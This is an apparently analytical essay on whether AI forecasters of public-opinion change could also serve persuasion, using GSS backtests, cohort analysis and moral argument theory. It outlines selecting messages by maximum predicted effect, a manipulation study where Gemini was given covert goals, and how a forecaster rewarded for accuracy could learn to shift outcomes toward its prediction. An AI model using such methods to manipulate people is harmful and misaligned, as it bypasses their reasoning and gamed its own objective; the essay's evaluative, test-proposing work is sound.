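# Forecasting opinion change: when skill at prediction becomes skill at persuasion

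## What opinion-change forecasters do and why they might learn to persuade

An opinion-change forecaster is a model trained, prompted or selected to predict how a population's views will shift. The population may be a country, an age group or the readers of a single message. Most recent forecasters are large language models, though a straight line fitted to old poll results is a cruder example. Researchers use forecasters to simulate surveys and to predict the results of experiments before running them. Some also propose using the forecasts to help decide what values an AI system should serve. The worry is that a model good at predicting what changes people's minds could also help someone persuade people.

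### What goes in and what comes out

The General Social Survey (GSS) has tracked American attitudes since 1972. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, runs the survey, which repeats a core set of questions with a national sample of adults. It has run about every two years since 1994, most recently in 2024. One question is: "What about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex?" Respondents can answer "always wrong", "almost always wrong", "wrong only sometimes" or "not wrong at all". In the unweighted counts in the GSS's *homosex* table for this question, "not wrong at all" made up 11% of substantive answers in 1973 and 62% in 2021.

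Ghenis (2026) turned this series into a forecasting problem in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* Ghenis told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that it was a social scientist in 2021 and gave it six readings: 11% in 1973, 13% in 1990, 29% in 2000, 42% in 2010, 57% in 2018 and 62% in 2021. The model had to predict the 2024 percentage, replying with a single number between 0 and 100. Ghenis did the same for other GSS questions, including ones on marijuana, abortion, the death penalty and trust in other people.

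The 2024 figure was 55%, a fall that the models did not predict. Some of the fall may come from changes in how the GSS conducts its interviews. They were mostly face to face until the pandemic, the 2021 round ran mainly on the web, and the rounds since have mixed web, telephone and in-person interviews. But those changes can't explain the drop that Gallup (2026) also recorded when asking whether same-sex relations are morally acceptable. Gallup's figure fell from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023 and has stayed near there since.

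The case for using such forecasts to choose an AI system's values is that present views may be mistaken. According to Gallup, 27% of American adults favoured legal same-sex marriage in 1996, and 71% did in 2022. A system built in 1996 to serve majority opinion would have served a view that most Americans gave up within a generation, and people may also abandon some of today's majority views. In Society in Silico's *Simulating Values*, Ghenis therefore proposes forecasting what people would value after long reflection and using that forecast as the target. It would consist of a range of value systems, each with its share of the population. Later surveys can check only forecasts of what people will come to value, so the proposal depends on those values being close to what people would endorse after reflecting well.

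### Trend forecasts and effect forecasts

What Ghenis asked GPT-4o for is a *trend forecast*: a prediction of where opinion will stand at a later date, given its history.

$$\text{trend forecast} = E[\text{opinion later} \mid \text{history}]$$

Here $E$ stands for the expected value, and whatever follows the bar is taken as known. An *effect forecast* is a prediction of how much a given message or event would move opinion, compared with its absence. For a message $m$:

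$$\text{effect forecast}(m) = E[\text{opinion} \mid m \text{ is sent}] - E[\text{opinion} \mid m \text{ is not sent}]$$

If a measure would have 50% support without an advertisement and 53% with it, the advertisement's effect is 3 percentage points (pp).

"Is sent" has to mean that someone intervenes to send the message. Suppose campaigns advertise mostly in towns where opinion is already moving in their favor. Those towns will then show more support than others even if the advertisements do nothing, and a model trained on those records would predict an effect that doesn't exist. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who sees the message, so they are the natural standard for judging effect forecasts.

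Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used that measure in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond to each experiment's materials, and derived predicted effects from the simulated answers. The predictions correlated with the real effects at r = 0.85, at least as strongly as human forecasters' predictions did.

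Predicting a single person's response to a whole conversation looks harder. For Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 1,035 people rated a belief from 0 to 100, discussed an everyday problem with a chatbot that in some conditions had a hidden aim, and rated the belief again. Language models predicted the shifts with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, and some models consistently over- or underestimated their size. (A before-and-after shift is not quite an effect in the sense above, because some people's ratings would have drifted anyway.)

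The practical difference between the two formulas is that the effect forecast has a slot for $m$. Anyone who can query the model can write a thousand messages, score each one and keep the best:

$$m^{*} = \arg\max_{m} \; \text{effect forecast}(m)$$

In a trend forecast, a user can vary only the historical data. Entering a false figure for 1990 would change the prediction for 2024, but nobody can change how people answered in 1990. Searching over different histories therefore can't produce an instruction that anyone could carry out.

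Researchers recognized early that the slot for $m$ could be used to develop messages. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) described pairing models that stand in for human targets with a generator of candidate messages, so that messages could be created, tested and refined "at silicon speed". *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) similarly notes that simulated sub-populations could serve as digital focus groups for testing messages.

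Some forecasters fall between the two types. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the World Values Survey, which repeats its questions across many countries, and groups respondents in China and the United States by sex, age, education and income. Its first model is a pure trend forecast that predicts a group's next answer from its previous one. Its second model also takes in major social events from the years in between, matched to the value behind each question, and reasons about their likely impact. Swapping one event for another can change the prediction, so a persuader could search for events that produce the answer they want. This is more useful for events a campaign can arrange, such as a march or a celebrity's announcement, than for events it can't, such as a recession. Because the model learned from history rather than from experiments, it may also attribute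 a change to an event when the change would have happened anyway.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*Persuasion* here means deliberately changing what someone thinks, by any means. *Manipulation* is persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a bias. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, also treat manipulation as a subset of persuasion. They contrast it with rational persuasion, in which the persuader offers facts, reasons and evidence, is open about the goal, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the listener examines it.

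A medical case in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) shows how close persuasion can come to manipulation. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. A surgeon who quotes the survival rate to get a yes is at least arguably manipulating the patient. Another surgeon might say openly that the operation is the better choice, give both figures, and explain what is likely to happen without surgery. That surgeon is also trying to change the patient's mind, and may well succeed, but persuades without manipulating because the method relies on the patient's own judgement.

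The boundary of manipulation is disputed, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges. Defenders of deliberate framing point out that the surgeon has to put one of the figures first. The encyclopedia compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. Defining manipulation as hidden influence also excludes guilt trips and nagging, which the target can hardly fail to notice but most people would call manipulative.

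A forecast of how far a message will shift opinion doesn't show whether the message is honest. A predicted gain of 3 percentage points could come from a sound statistic or a false rumour. Detecting manipulative tactics doesn't show how large the effect will be, either. Shen and colleagues found that the manipulative strategies in a conversation did not track how far the person's belief moved. Anyone who picks messages by predicted effect alone will pick a dishonest one whenever it has the largest predicted effect.

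### The dual-use argument

The argument that forecasting skill brings persuasive power with it has three premises.

1. *Causes:* accurate forecasts of opinion change need knowledge of what causes it.
2. *Levers:* some of those causes are things that people can act on.
3. *Use:* whoever holds the model can use it to act on them.

If all three premises hold, whoever has an accurate forecaster has some power over the opinions it predicts. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, on the forum LessWrong, argues more broadly that human values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how values change. That argument applies to recommendation feeds and chatbots as well as forecasters. The dual-use argument is easier to test because it is narrower and each of its premises can fail separately.

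A forecaster can predict a steady trend without knowing what causes it. A straight line through the GSS readings of 42% in 2010 and 57% in 2018 gives just under 63% for 2021, and the survey found 62%. The line uses no information about why anybody changed their mind. Extended to 2024, it gives 68%, but the actual figure was 55%. A good record on a steady series is therefore no evidence that a forecaster has learned causes. Better evidence comes from backtests (tests in which a forecaster predicts past data it has not seen) on series that changed direction, and from predictions of the results of randomised experiments.

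How much success on experiments proves is disputed. Ghenis reads the r = 0.85 result as a sign that language models have learned causal patterns in human behaviour. Bickley, of the School of Economics and Finance at Queensland University of Technology, responded to a later version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, by cautioning that predicting people's responses is not the same as understanding people. A model might do well because a new experiment resembles old ones in its training data. Someone choosing messages doesn't need the model to understand people, but does need its ranking to hold up on messages unlike those it has seen, so a test of this premise should use such messages.

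*Simulating Values* lists several forces behind fifty years of change in the GSS: younger cohorts replacing older ones, people getting to know someone gay, shifts that speed up past a threshold, and moral arguments becoming clearer. No message can speed up cohort replacement, so a forecaster whose accuracy came from birth years would give a campaigner very little to use. But anyone can easily repeat an argument. Forecasting moral opinion from the arguments available to each side tests how much of the change those arguments account for. The more they account for, the more of the change a persuader could hope to cause by supplying them.

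Even a forecaster that knows a lot about what causes opinions to change might add nothing in practice, because its holder may already have a language model that writes persuasively or the money to test messages on real people. Testing the premise about use therefore requires experiments that randomly assign people to see either the forecaster's top-ranked message or one chosen without its help, and that measure the difference in opinion change in percentage points. Comparing this gain with what the holder's other options achieve would then show whether the holder could have got it without the forecaster.

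### From forecast to influence

A forecast can turn into influence by three routes:

- *Selection:* someone produces several candidate messages and sends the one that the forecaster scores highest.
- *Transfer:* a model writes more persuasively itself because its developers trained it to forecast.
- *Publication:* people learn what the forecast is and change their views in response to it.

Using a forecaster to choose the most persuasive message requires forecasts of how each message would change opinion. But a forecaster that nobody can use this way may still move opinion if a newspaper publishes its trend forecasts, because hearing that most people will soon accept something can influence readers.

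All three routes concern what a forecaster makes possible, not whether any person or AI system has a reason to take them. *Simulating Values* concedes that value forecasting "could be used for manipulation" but replies that the same is true of all social science, and that understanding doesn't require manipulation. That is a fair point about reasons, but it doesn't address how much manipulation forecasting would make possible.

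Akbulut and colleagues separated two similar questions when they tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. They measured *efficacy*, or whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour, and *propensity*, or how often the model used manipulative cues. To see how much propensity depended on instructions, they gave the model a covert goal in two conditions, telling it to use manipulative cues in one and not to deceive in the other. How often the cues appeared did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds, so a low score on one measure does not guarantee a low score on the other.

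Campaigns and advertisers have an obvious reason to use a forecaster for persuasion, and training can give an AI system a reason too. Developers can use an effect forecaster as a reward model, which scores candidate outputs, and train a second model to write whatever scores highest. The second model is then rewarded for moving opinion. An AI system can also be rewarded for moving opinion if its value target, the statement or measure of values it is built to serve, depends on what people will think later and the system can influence what they think.

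Even a reward for accuracy alone can teach a forecaster to persuade. A forecaster's error is the gap between its prediction and the survey result, and it shrinks if either one moves toward the other. The result of a survey from 1990 is fixed, but a forecast can change the result of a future survey if the respondents see it before they answer. Training that rewards a small error doesn't distinguish between predicting the result more accurately and moving the result toward the prediction.

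## Finding out whether the forecaster has learned trends or causes

The dual-use argument assumes that forecasting opinion change accurately requires knowing what causes it. The strongest counterexample is *cohort replacement*, in which older people die, younger people with different views reach adulthood, and national opinion shifts even if no one ever changes their mind. A forecaster can predict this kind of change very well without knowing anything about how to persuade people.

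### Opinion can move while everyone's mind stays put

Imagine an adult population of ten equal birth groups. Support for some measure stands at 20% in the oldest group, 25% in the next, and so on up to 65% in the youngest, for an average of 42.5%. The oldest group then dies out and a new one enters at 70%, raising the average to 47.5%.

$$\text{change} = \text{share replaced} \times (\text{newcomers' support} - \text{leavers' support}) = 0.1 \times (70 - 20) = 5 \text{ pp}$$

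Nobody has changed their mind. If every later group enters 5 points above the one before it, support climbs 5 pp at each replacement, and a straight line through the old poll results predicts the next one exactly. (Something in the newcomers' upbringing did produce the 70%, so a persuader with decades to spare could work on the next cohort.)

It is hard to measure how much real change works this way. *Cohorts and Cultural Change* (Vaisey, 2023) separates three influences on survey answers: growing older, events that affect everyone at the time, and early experiences shared by a birth cohort. But a survey provides only two independent facts about these three influences, because a person's age is the survey year minus the birth year. A cohort's support could stay at 40% for twenty years because its members kept their views, or because ageing lowered their support as fast as events raised it,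 and the averages would be the same in both cases.

In *Cultural Fragmentation or Acquired Dispositions?*, Vaisey and Lizardo (2016) estimated how much of the variation in opinion over time comes from events and how much from cohorts. Their evidence from a range of GSS questions suggested that cohort replacement was the more likely source of change.

Panel studies, which interview the same people repeatedly, can check whether individuals change. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used 183 GSS questions that the same people answered three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. If people really update their views, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does, because it already reflects whatever changed in between. If people have a settled view and merely wobble around it, the first and second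 answers should predict the third equally well. The model for a person's three answers $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ is

$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \phi\beta y_2 + (1-\phi)\beta y_1$$

A value of $\phi$ near 1 indicates lasting change, and a value near 0.5 indicates a settled view. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change, and most of the rest showed only weak signs. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people. It was also somewhat more common in public behaviour, such as churchgoing, than in private attitudes.

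Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same data with a method that has to fit all three answers rather than just the last. Treating each question in each panel separately gave them 536 cases. The settled model fitted better in 71% of them and the updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in every panel for only three questions: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home.

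These results make cohort replacement a serious alternative to persuasion as an explanation of opinion change, but they don't show that adults can't be persuaded. Each panel covered only about four years, and neither method can estimate what share of people changed. A net shift of one percentage point a year could involve as few as four people in a hundred over four years, which is easy to miss but enough to decide an election.

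Newer work also finds more change. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* measures how much people change, whereas the earlier studies tested whether they change at all. Across 609 items from seven surveys in five countries, it reports that change within individuals is common but generally small. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites evidence from long-running panels that views shift after major life transitions, many of which a four-year panel would miss.

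Attitudes to gay rights are among the exceptions that Kiley and Vaisey identified, and rough arithmetic supports that classification. If the ten groups in the example span sixty years of adult life, a new group replaces an old one every six years, which raises support by just under 7 pp in eight years. In the GSS, acceptance of same-sex relations rose by 15 pp between 2010 and 2018. The example also overstates the effect of replacement, because it assumes a gap of 50 points between the newcomers and the people they replace. The gap in the 2021 GSS was 26 points, with 79% of people under thirty and 53% of those aged 65 and over seeing nothing wrong with same-sex relations. Most of the rise probably came from adults changing their answers.

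### What the Ghenis backtest found

Same-sex relations are therefore a better test of causal knowledge than most topics, and Ghenis used them for the main forecast in the preprint of 23 February 2026. The preprint also covers 16 other GSS questions, on subjects including school prayer, women in politics, premarital sex, gun permits and public spending. The prompts gave past percentages but no news or arguments.

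Ghenis compared the language models with four simple methods. One repeats the last reading, and another fits a straight line. The other two are standard time-series tools. The ARIMA model predicts the next change from the previous one, and Holt's exponential smoothing tracks a level and a slope, giving recent readings more weight.

The preprint's introduction gives the language models a 2.2-fold advantage over the last three methods on historical data, but its conclusion relies on a smaller figure, 1.44. That figure comes from a test in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, received data up to 2010 and forecast the 2024 results for 16 questions. Its average error was 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for repeating the 2010 results.

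Achieving that gain takes very little knowledge. The share of people giving the liberal answer rose on 13 of the 16 questions, so always predicting a rise would get 13 directions right. The model got 14. (The text gives 15, but the table marks two as wrong.) Adding 8 points to every 2010 figure would have produced an average error of 6.1, slightly lower than the model's. Nobody in 2010 could have known to add 8, but a hunch that opinion would generally become more liberal could account for the whole result. The model mostly predicted far too little change where opinion moved furthest. For example, support for legal abortion for any reason rose from 44% to 60%, but the model forecast 46%.

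Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so it can't have included the 2024 results, but it may well have included GSS results up to 2018. That would make a nominal fourteen-year forecast closer to a six-year one. The problem is worse for forecasts of years before 2021, because the training data could have included the figures the model had to predict. This undermines the 2.2-fold advantage. Ghenis acknowledges the risk for GPT-3.5 and for the early runs with Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model whose training data reached into 2024.

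GPT-4o provides the cleanest test because its training data ended in October 2023, before NORC collected the new responses between April and December 2024. The model forecast that 69% would see nothing wrong with same-sex relations, with a 90% interval from 66% to 72%, but the survey figure was 55%. For marijuana legalisation, the forecast was 73%, with an interval from 70% to 76%, and the survey figure was 68.5%. On same-sex relations, the model did no better than a straight line through the 2010 and 2018 readings, which gives almost the same forecast.

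Even in this test, only the final answer is free of possible contamination from training data. Gallup's figure for moral acceptance had already dropped in 2023, and news of that may have reached GPT-4o's training data. But the prompt set the date as 2021, which may have kept the model from using later information. The model could have missed the drop because its training data didn't include it or because it followed the prompt.

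### Whether opinion really fell

If the survey's move to the web caused the 2024 fall, GPT-4o's forecast would look less bad. Ghenis notes that people may answer sensitive questions more candidly on a web form than to an interviewer, which could lower reported acceptance.

The timing doesn't fit that explanation. *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2021 round as remote-only. In 2022, 46% of respondents answered on the web and 44% face to face. If the candour theory were right, the return of interviewers should have raised reported acceptance.

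Most of the fall also happened between two rounds that used the same design. Acceptance was 62% in 2021, 61% in 2022 and 55% in 2024, and NORC's *What's New in 2024* confirms that the 2024 round collected data the same way as the 2022 round. NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* lists the question on same-sex relations among those less likely to be affected by how people take the survey. It lists the question on spending to help Black Americans, which Ghenis treats as a second reversal, among those that probably are affected.

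Web responses may have distorted the earlier rise, from 57% in 2018 to 62% in 2021, more than the fall. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* finds that in-person and telephone responses were closer than web responses to 2016–2018 levels on 70% of 143 attitude questions. NORC still warns that changes in survey method may partly explain any departure from older trends since 2021. The size of the fall is therefore uncertain, but a real fall is likely, especially since Gallup found one in a separate survey.

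Cohort replacement can't explain the fall. In 2024, acceptance was 69% among people under thirty and 45% among those aged 65 and over, so replacement was still pushing the total up. But Ghenis found that acceptance fell by 7 to 10 points in every age group. By party, the largest fall was among Republicans, from 43% to 36%. Fortune (2026) reports a similar pattern in Gallup's polling on same-sex marriage, where most of the decline comes from Republicans. Ghenis interprets the GSS pattern as a political backlash. If that's right, a forecaster needed to know something about American politics that it couldn't learn from the six percentages in its prompt to see the fall coming.

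Ghenis also suggests that the fall may be short-term noise on top of a 48-year rise and so matters little for long-range forecasts. That may be true, but if we dismiss a missed reversal as noise and count a continued rise as success, no result can count against the forecaster. Researchers can at least check GPT-4o's longer-range forecasts, 66% acceptance in 2030 and 75% in 2050, against later surveys.

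A much larger study suggests that the miss was not due to chance. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, how people in a given country had answered the same question in two different years. They built 10,360 such pairs from surveys in 72 countries. Where opinion had shifted noticeably, both of a model's predictions were closer to one year's results than to the other's in 80–87% of pairs, as if opinion had barely changed. When shifts were larger, the models predicted the direction better but captured a smaller share of the change.

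The differences between topics matter more here. For strong shifts on family and life priorities, the models got the direction right in 82–94% of cases. On democracy and social inequality, they were right about 50% of the time. A plausible reason is that family attitudes change steadily from one generation to the next, while views on democracy respond to events. All of these surveys had ended by 2022, so the newer models may well have been trained on the results and still failed to reproduce the change.

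### Why a good trend forecast says little about persuasion

A forecast of 55% from GPT-4o would have been impressive, but it wouldn't have shown that the model could persuade anyone, because the GSS task doesn't involve comparing messages.

There is a close parallel in physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on simulated planetary orbits until it could accurately predict paths in solar systems it had never seen. They then gave it a small set of examples showing the gravitational force on each planet and had it predict forces elsewhere. Its predictions were poor, and the law that best described them changed with the set of solar systems and never resembled Newton's. The model had learned to continue orbits without learning what holds planets in them, so it would not have helped anyone work out how to change a planet's path.

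Bad trend forecasts also don't show that a model is bad at predicting persuasion, so they aren't a good reason to approve it. To predict the 2024 reading, a model had to anticipate which political events would happen and how much each would matter, neither of which it needs to predict the effect of an advertisement. A model could therefore miss every reversal in the GSS and still be good at ranking advertisements.

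### The theorem on the other side

The best argument that good prediction does require causal knowledge is a mathematical one. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent which performs well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. They measure performance by *regret*, the gap between the best achievable expected score and the agent's own:

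$$\delta = E^{\pi^*}[U] - E^{\pi}[U]$$

Here $U$ is the score, $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing answers and $\pi^*$ is the best possible way. If regret is zero under every change in the required range, an observer can reconstruct from the agent's choices which variables cause which, and how strongly. If regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to $\delta$.

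An invented referendum shows how the reconstruction works. The measure passes with probability 0.8 if a television station broadcasts a certain argument and 0.3 if it doesn't. A forecaster bets on "pass" or "fail" and always makes the better bet. An observer who doesn't know the two probabilities tells the forecaster that the station will broadcast with probability $p$, then varies $p$ and watches the bets. They switch from "fail" to "pass" where

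$$0.8p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.5, \quad \text{so } p = 0.4$$

Next the observer describes an arrangement in which the station broadcasts with probability $p$, and otherwise a court blocks the measure. Now the bets switch where $0.8p = 0.5$, at $p = 0.625$. The observer divides 0.5 by 0.625 to get the 0.8, then puts that into the first equation to get the 0.3. The observer has learned from the bets alone that the broadcast raises the chance of passing by 50 percentage points. Richens and Everitt's proof extends the same idea to whole networks of causes.

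For an opinion forecaster, this would turn the first premise of the dual-use argument into a theorem, provided that the forecaster met the conditions. There are four main ones:

- *The best answer has to depend on circumstances.* It does, since the right forecast of support changes when the things that affect support change.
- *The agent's answer can't affect the outcome.* A private forecast satisfies this. A published forecast that moves opinion doesn't, but Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a similar result for agents whose actions affect their environment.
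- *The agent knows what has changed.* An effect forecaster does, because the message is part of the question. The models in the GSS backtest saw only years and percentages.
- *The agent does well under every local intervention on every variable in the environment, and under every mixture of these.* A local intervention changes one variable by a rule that ignores the others, such as making sure that everybody hears an argument. No opinion forecaster comes close to this.

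Historical data can't show that a forecaster meets the last condition, because the record contains only one course of events, and even a perfect score on it would cover a tiny part of the range that the theorem requires. GPT-4o failed on one of the few changes that the record does contain. The theorem therefore doesn't show that today's opinion forecasters have causal models. They may still have them, because an agent can know causes without meeting the theorem's conditions.

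Richens and Everitt expect, but don't prove, that agents which can handle a smaller range of changes will have learned some of the causal relationships. That may be enough for a persuader. A forecaster that reliably predicts the effects of many different messages on one issue could be useful to a campaign even if it had learned nothing about inflation, schooling or the birth rate.

Richens and Everitt point out that data on two things that vary together generally can't show which causes which. Suppose acceptance of gay people and the number of people with an openly gay friend rise together. Friendship may produce acceptance, or growing acceptance may let more people come out. Those two series alone aren't enough for a model to learn which explanation is right, but it can still forecast one from the other as long as both keep rising. A campaign deciding whether to spend money on personal stories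 needs to know whether friendship produces acceptance. Language models are trained on reports of experiments as well as survey tables, so they could have learned the answer, but only a test can show whether they did.

### How to test for causal knowledge

In every test, testers should write down the forecasts before the results exist, or at least use only results that appeared after the model's training data ended. They can also check for leaked answers by comparing accuracy on survey years before and after that cutoff. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security Surveys* (2026) sets up this comparison with annual surveys of computer-security staff from 2017 to 2025. A sharp drop in accuracy after the cutoff suggests the model had seen the earlier answers. Predictions that barely vary from year to year suggest it isn't tracking time at all.

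**Compare it with a demographic baseline.** This is the cheapest test, so it makes sense to run it first. The baseline assumes that every birth cohort keeps its present views while the population ages:

$$\hat{S}_{\text{later}} = \sum_{c} w_{c,\text{later}} \; s_{c,\text{now}}$$

Here $s_{c,\text{now}}$ is the current support in cohort $c$ and $w_{c,\text{later}}$ is the share of adults that the cohort will form at the later date. New adults are assumed to have the same level of support as the youngest cohort in the survey. In the ten-group example, this formula predicts a rise of 4.5 pp when the true rise is 5 pp. Repeating the last reading misses by the full 5 pp, so a forecaster could do much better than that by knowing only people's ages. None of the four baselines in the GSS backtest uses age. *A New Compendium of Trends in the General Social Survey, 1972–2018* (Hout, 2020) catalogues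 period and cohort trends for 276 repeating items and is a good place to look for questions where the two differ.

A forecaster has to beat this baseline to show that it has learned something about how opinion changes within cohorts, and not just about changes in the makeup of the population. Even then, it may have learned only the general trend within cohorts.

**The forecaster should be tested on turning points.** The test set should mix series that changed direction with similar series that didn't, because otherwise a model that always predicts a reversal would score well. The test should also measure whether the model gets the timing right. *RAP* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents forecast shifts in research attention, compares an agent's accuracy with the accuracy expected after shuffling the same answers across dates. The agents changed their forecasts over time, but they didn't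 reliably identify when attention would shift.

This test is more useful when run twice, once with only the numbers and once with a dated account of events up to the forecast added. If the model predicts turning points only when it has the events, it has learned some connection between events and opinion, though that connection could still be a correlation. If it misses them on both runs, that suggests it is extrapolating, but for the reasons above it doesn't show that the model lacks persuasive skill.

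**One test uses issues with no polling history**, which give the model no trend to extend. The 2024 GSS included its first module on digital societies and new items on reparations, and a later round that repeats them will show how opinion moved. The test scores the model's forecast of the change between the two rounds rather than the level, which is too easy to guess from how Democrats and Republicans answer similar questions. If a model does well on old issues and badly on new ones, it was relying mostly on the past data it was given. Doing well on new issues means it has applied something it learned elsewhere, perhaps a cause or perhaps just an analogy with an older controversy.

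**In one test, the model has to predict the effects of messages tried in randomised experiments that it can't have read about.** This is the only one of the four tests that checks causal knowledge directly. The test messages should include some that had no effect, some that backfired, and some arguments that supporters repeat constantly but that persuade nobody. A model that has learned only which arguments go with which opinions will overrate the last kind. Success is evidence of knowledge that a persuader could use, at least for messages like the ones tested.

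If the forecaster does poorly here, testers need to run one more check, similar to Vafa and colleagues' experiment with forces. They can train the forecaster on a small set of experimental results and then ask it about different messages on different issues. If a few dozen examples turn a trend forecaster into a good effect forecaster, the model probably already contained much of the relevant knowledge, and anyone who gets access to its weights could bring that knowledge out with equally little training.

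A forecaster that predicts experiments well but misses turning points calls for more caution than one with the opposite record. Predicting a turning point requires guessing what will happen in the world, but a persuader doesn't have to guess because they choose the message.

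## A worked case: forecasting moral opinion from the arguments on each side

It is hard to tell what a language model relies on when it forecasts opinion. Moral argument theory, which Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling proposed in 2015, leads to a much simpler forecaster. Its main input is the kinds of argument that people connect with each side of a moral question, which it uses to predict how opinion will change. Campaigners can supply arguments, so this is a good case for checking whether something that predicts opinion change can also produce it.

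### Why some arguments should win

The theory builds on moral foundations theory, a psychological account in which moral arguments appeal to a few basic concerns. *Individualizing* arguments appeal to harm, fairness or liberty. *Binding* arguments appeal to loyalty, authority or purity. When researchers ask people what matters to their moral judgements, liberals mostly choose the individualizing concerns, while conservatives give weight to both kinds. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, list four assumptions:

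1. People hear arguments for different opinions in daily life, from each other and from the media.
2. Individualizing arguments matter to both liberals and conservatives, but binding arguments matter only to conservatives.
3. People broadly agree on which kinds of argument can support which opinion.
4. People are more likely to change their minds when they hear a kind of argument that matters to them.

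An opinion has the *argument advantage* when individualizing arguments support it better than they support the opposing opinion. Such an opinion should gain ground, and faster when the advantage is larger.

It is less obvious why conservatives would move, since both kinds of argument work on them. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, answer this with a formal model. Suppose half of liberals and half of conservatives accept same-sex marriage, so everyone hears both sides equally often. Liberals respond more to the fairness arguments for it than to the purity arguments against it, and acceptance among them grows. Conservatives respond equally to both and at first stay where they are. But as more liberals come to accept same-sex marriage, conservatives hear the case for it more often than the case against, and they start to follow:

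$$C_{t+1} - C_t = d\,s\,q\,(L_t - C_t)$$

Here $L$ and $C$ are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, and $q$ is the liberal share of the population. In each time step, a person hears an argument with probability $d$, and an argument for the other side changes a conservative's mind with probability $s$.

### From a tick-list to a forecast

To measure argument advantage, researchers ask participants a yes-or-no question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. Participants then see a list of generic arguments. The three for fairness, for example, are that someone acts unfairly, that some people are treated differently from others, and that someone is denied their rights. Participants tick the ones that support their own answer and, separately, the ones they would expect an opponent to use. The score averages the difference over the $n$ individualizing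 arguments:

$$AA = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(p_k - p'_k\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of participants who tick argument $k$ for the opinion and $p'_k$ is the share who tick it for the opposite opinion. If 50% think "someone is denied his or her rights" supports an opinion and 10% think it supports the opposite, that argument contributes 0.4. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means that the opposite opinion has the advantage.

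People who agree with an opinion and people who disagree with it produce nearly the same score. This matters because if people ticked more arguments for their own side, the score would just measure how many people held each opinion. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, made similar comparisons between men and women, age groups and education levels, and also compared the United States with Britain, Israel and Brazil.

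The forecast works with the *logit* of support, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. If $y$ is the share who hold an opinion, $\text{logit}(y) = \ln\frac{y}{1-y}$. Working in logits keeps forecasts between 0 and 100%. Each year the logit moves by a fixed amount $c$:

$$\text{logit}(y_{T+\tau}) = \text{logit}(y_T) + c\,\tau, \qquad c = \alpha + \beta \times AA$$

where $T$ is the starting year and $\tau$ is the number of years ahead.

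In an invented example, an opinion has 60% support and an argument advantage of 0.3, with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Then $c = 0.03$ a year, or 0.3 over ten years. The logit of 60% is 0.405, so the forecast logit after ten years is 0.705, or about 67% support.

Strimling and colleagues measured the past trend on each of 97 GSS questions, then fitted a line relating those trends to the argument advantages. This gave $\alpha = 0.00$ and $\beta = 0.24$. With these values, the same opinion would reach just over 75% in ten years. Because $\alpha$ is zero, an opinion with no advantage isn't expected to move, and the tick-list alone determines the direction of every forecast. Past polling sets only the general speed. The method can therefore forecast opinion on questions that no survey has asked, which a trend line can't do.

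### The test on the 2021 survey

The method did well on old data. In forecasts from 2010 of 63 opinions in 2018, its root-mean-square error was 4.5 points, compared with 5.3 for projecting each question's past trend and 6.7 for assuming no change. However, participants filled in the tick-lists well after 2010, when they could have had some idea of which side was winning.

A fairer test came from the next round of the GSS. Before its release, Strimling and colleagues preregistered forecasts for 102 opinions, publicly fixing both the forecasts and the scoring method. The pandemic delayed the survey from 2020 to 2021, so they extended the forecasts by a year. The survey covered 60 of the 102 opinions.

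| | Argument advantage | Past trend | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 60 opinions** | | | |
| Mean squared error (preregistered) | 29.7 | 29.7 | 32.7 |
| Direction correct | 68% | 60% | – |
| Variance explained | 13% | 11% | – |
| **Without 14 event-linked opinions** | | | |
| Mean squared error | 15.7 | 18.3 | 21.3 |
| Direction correct | 76% | 61% | – |
| Variance explained | 39% | 15% | – |

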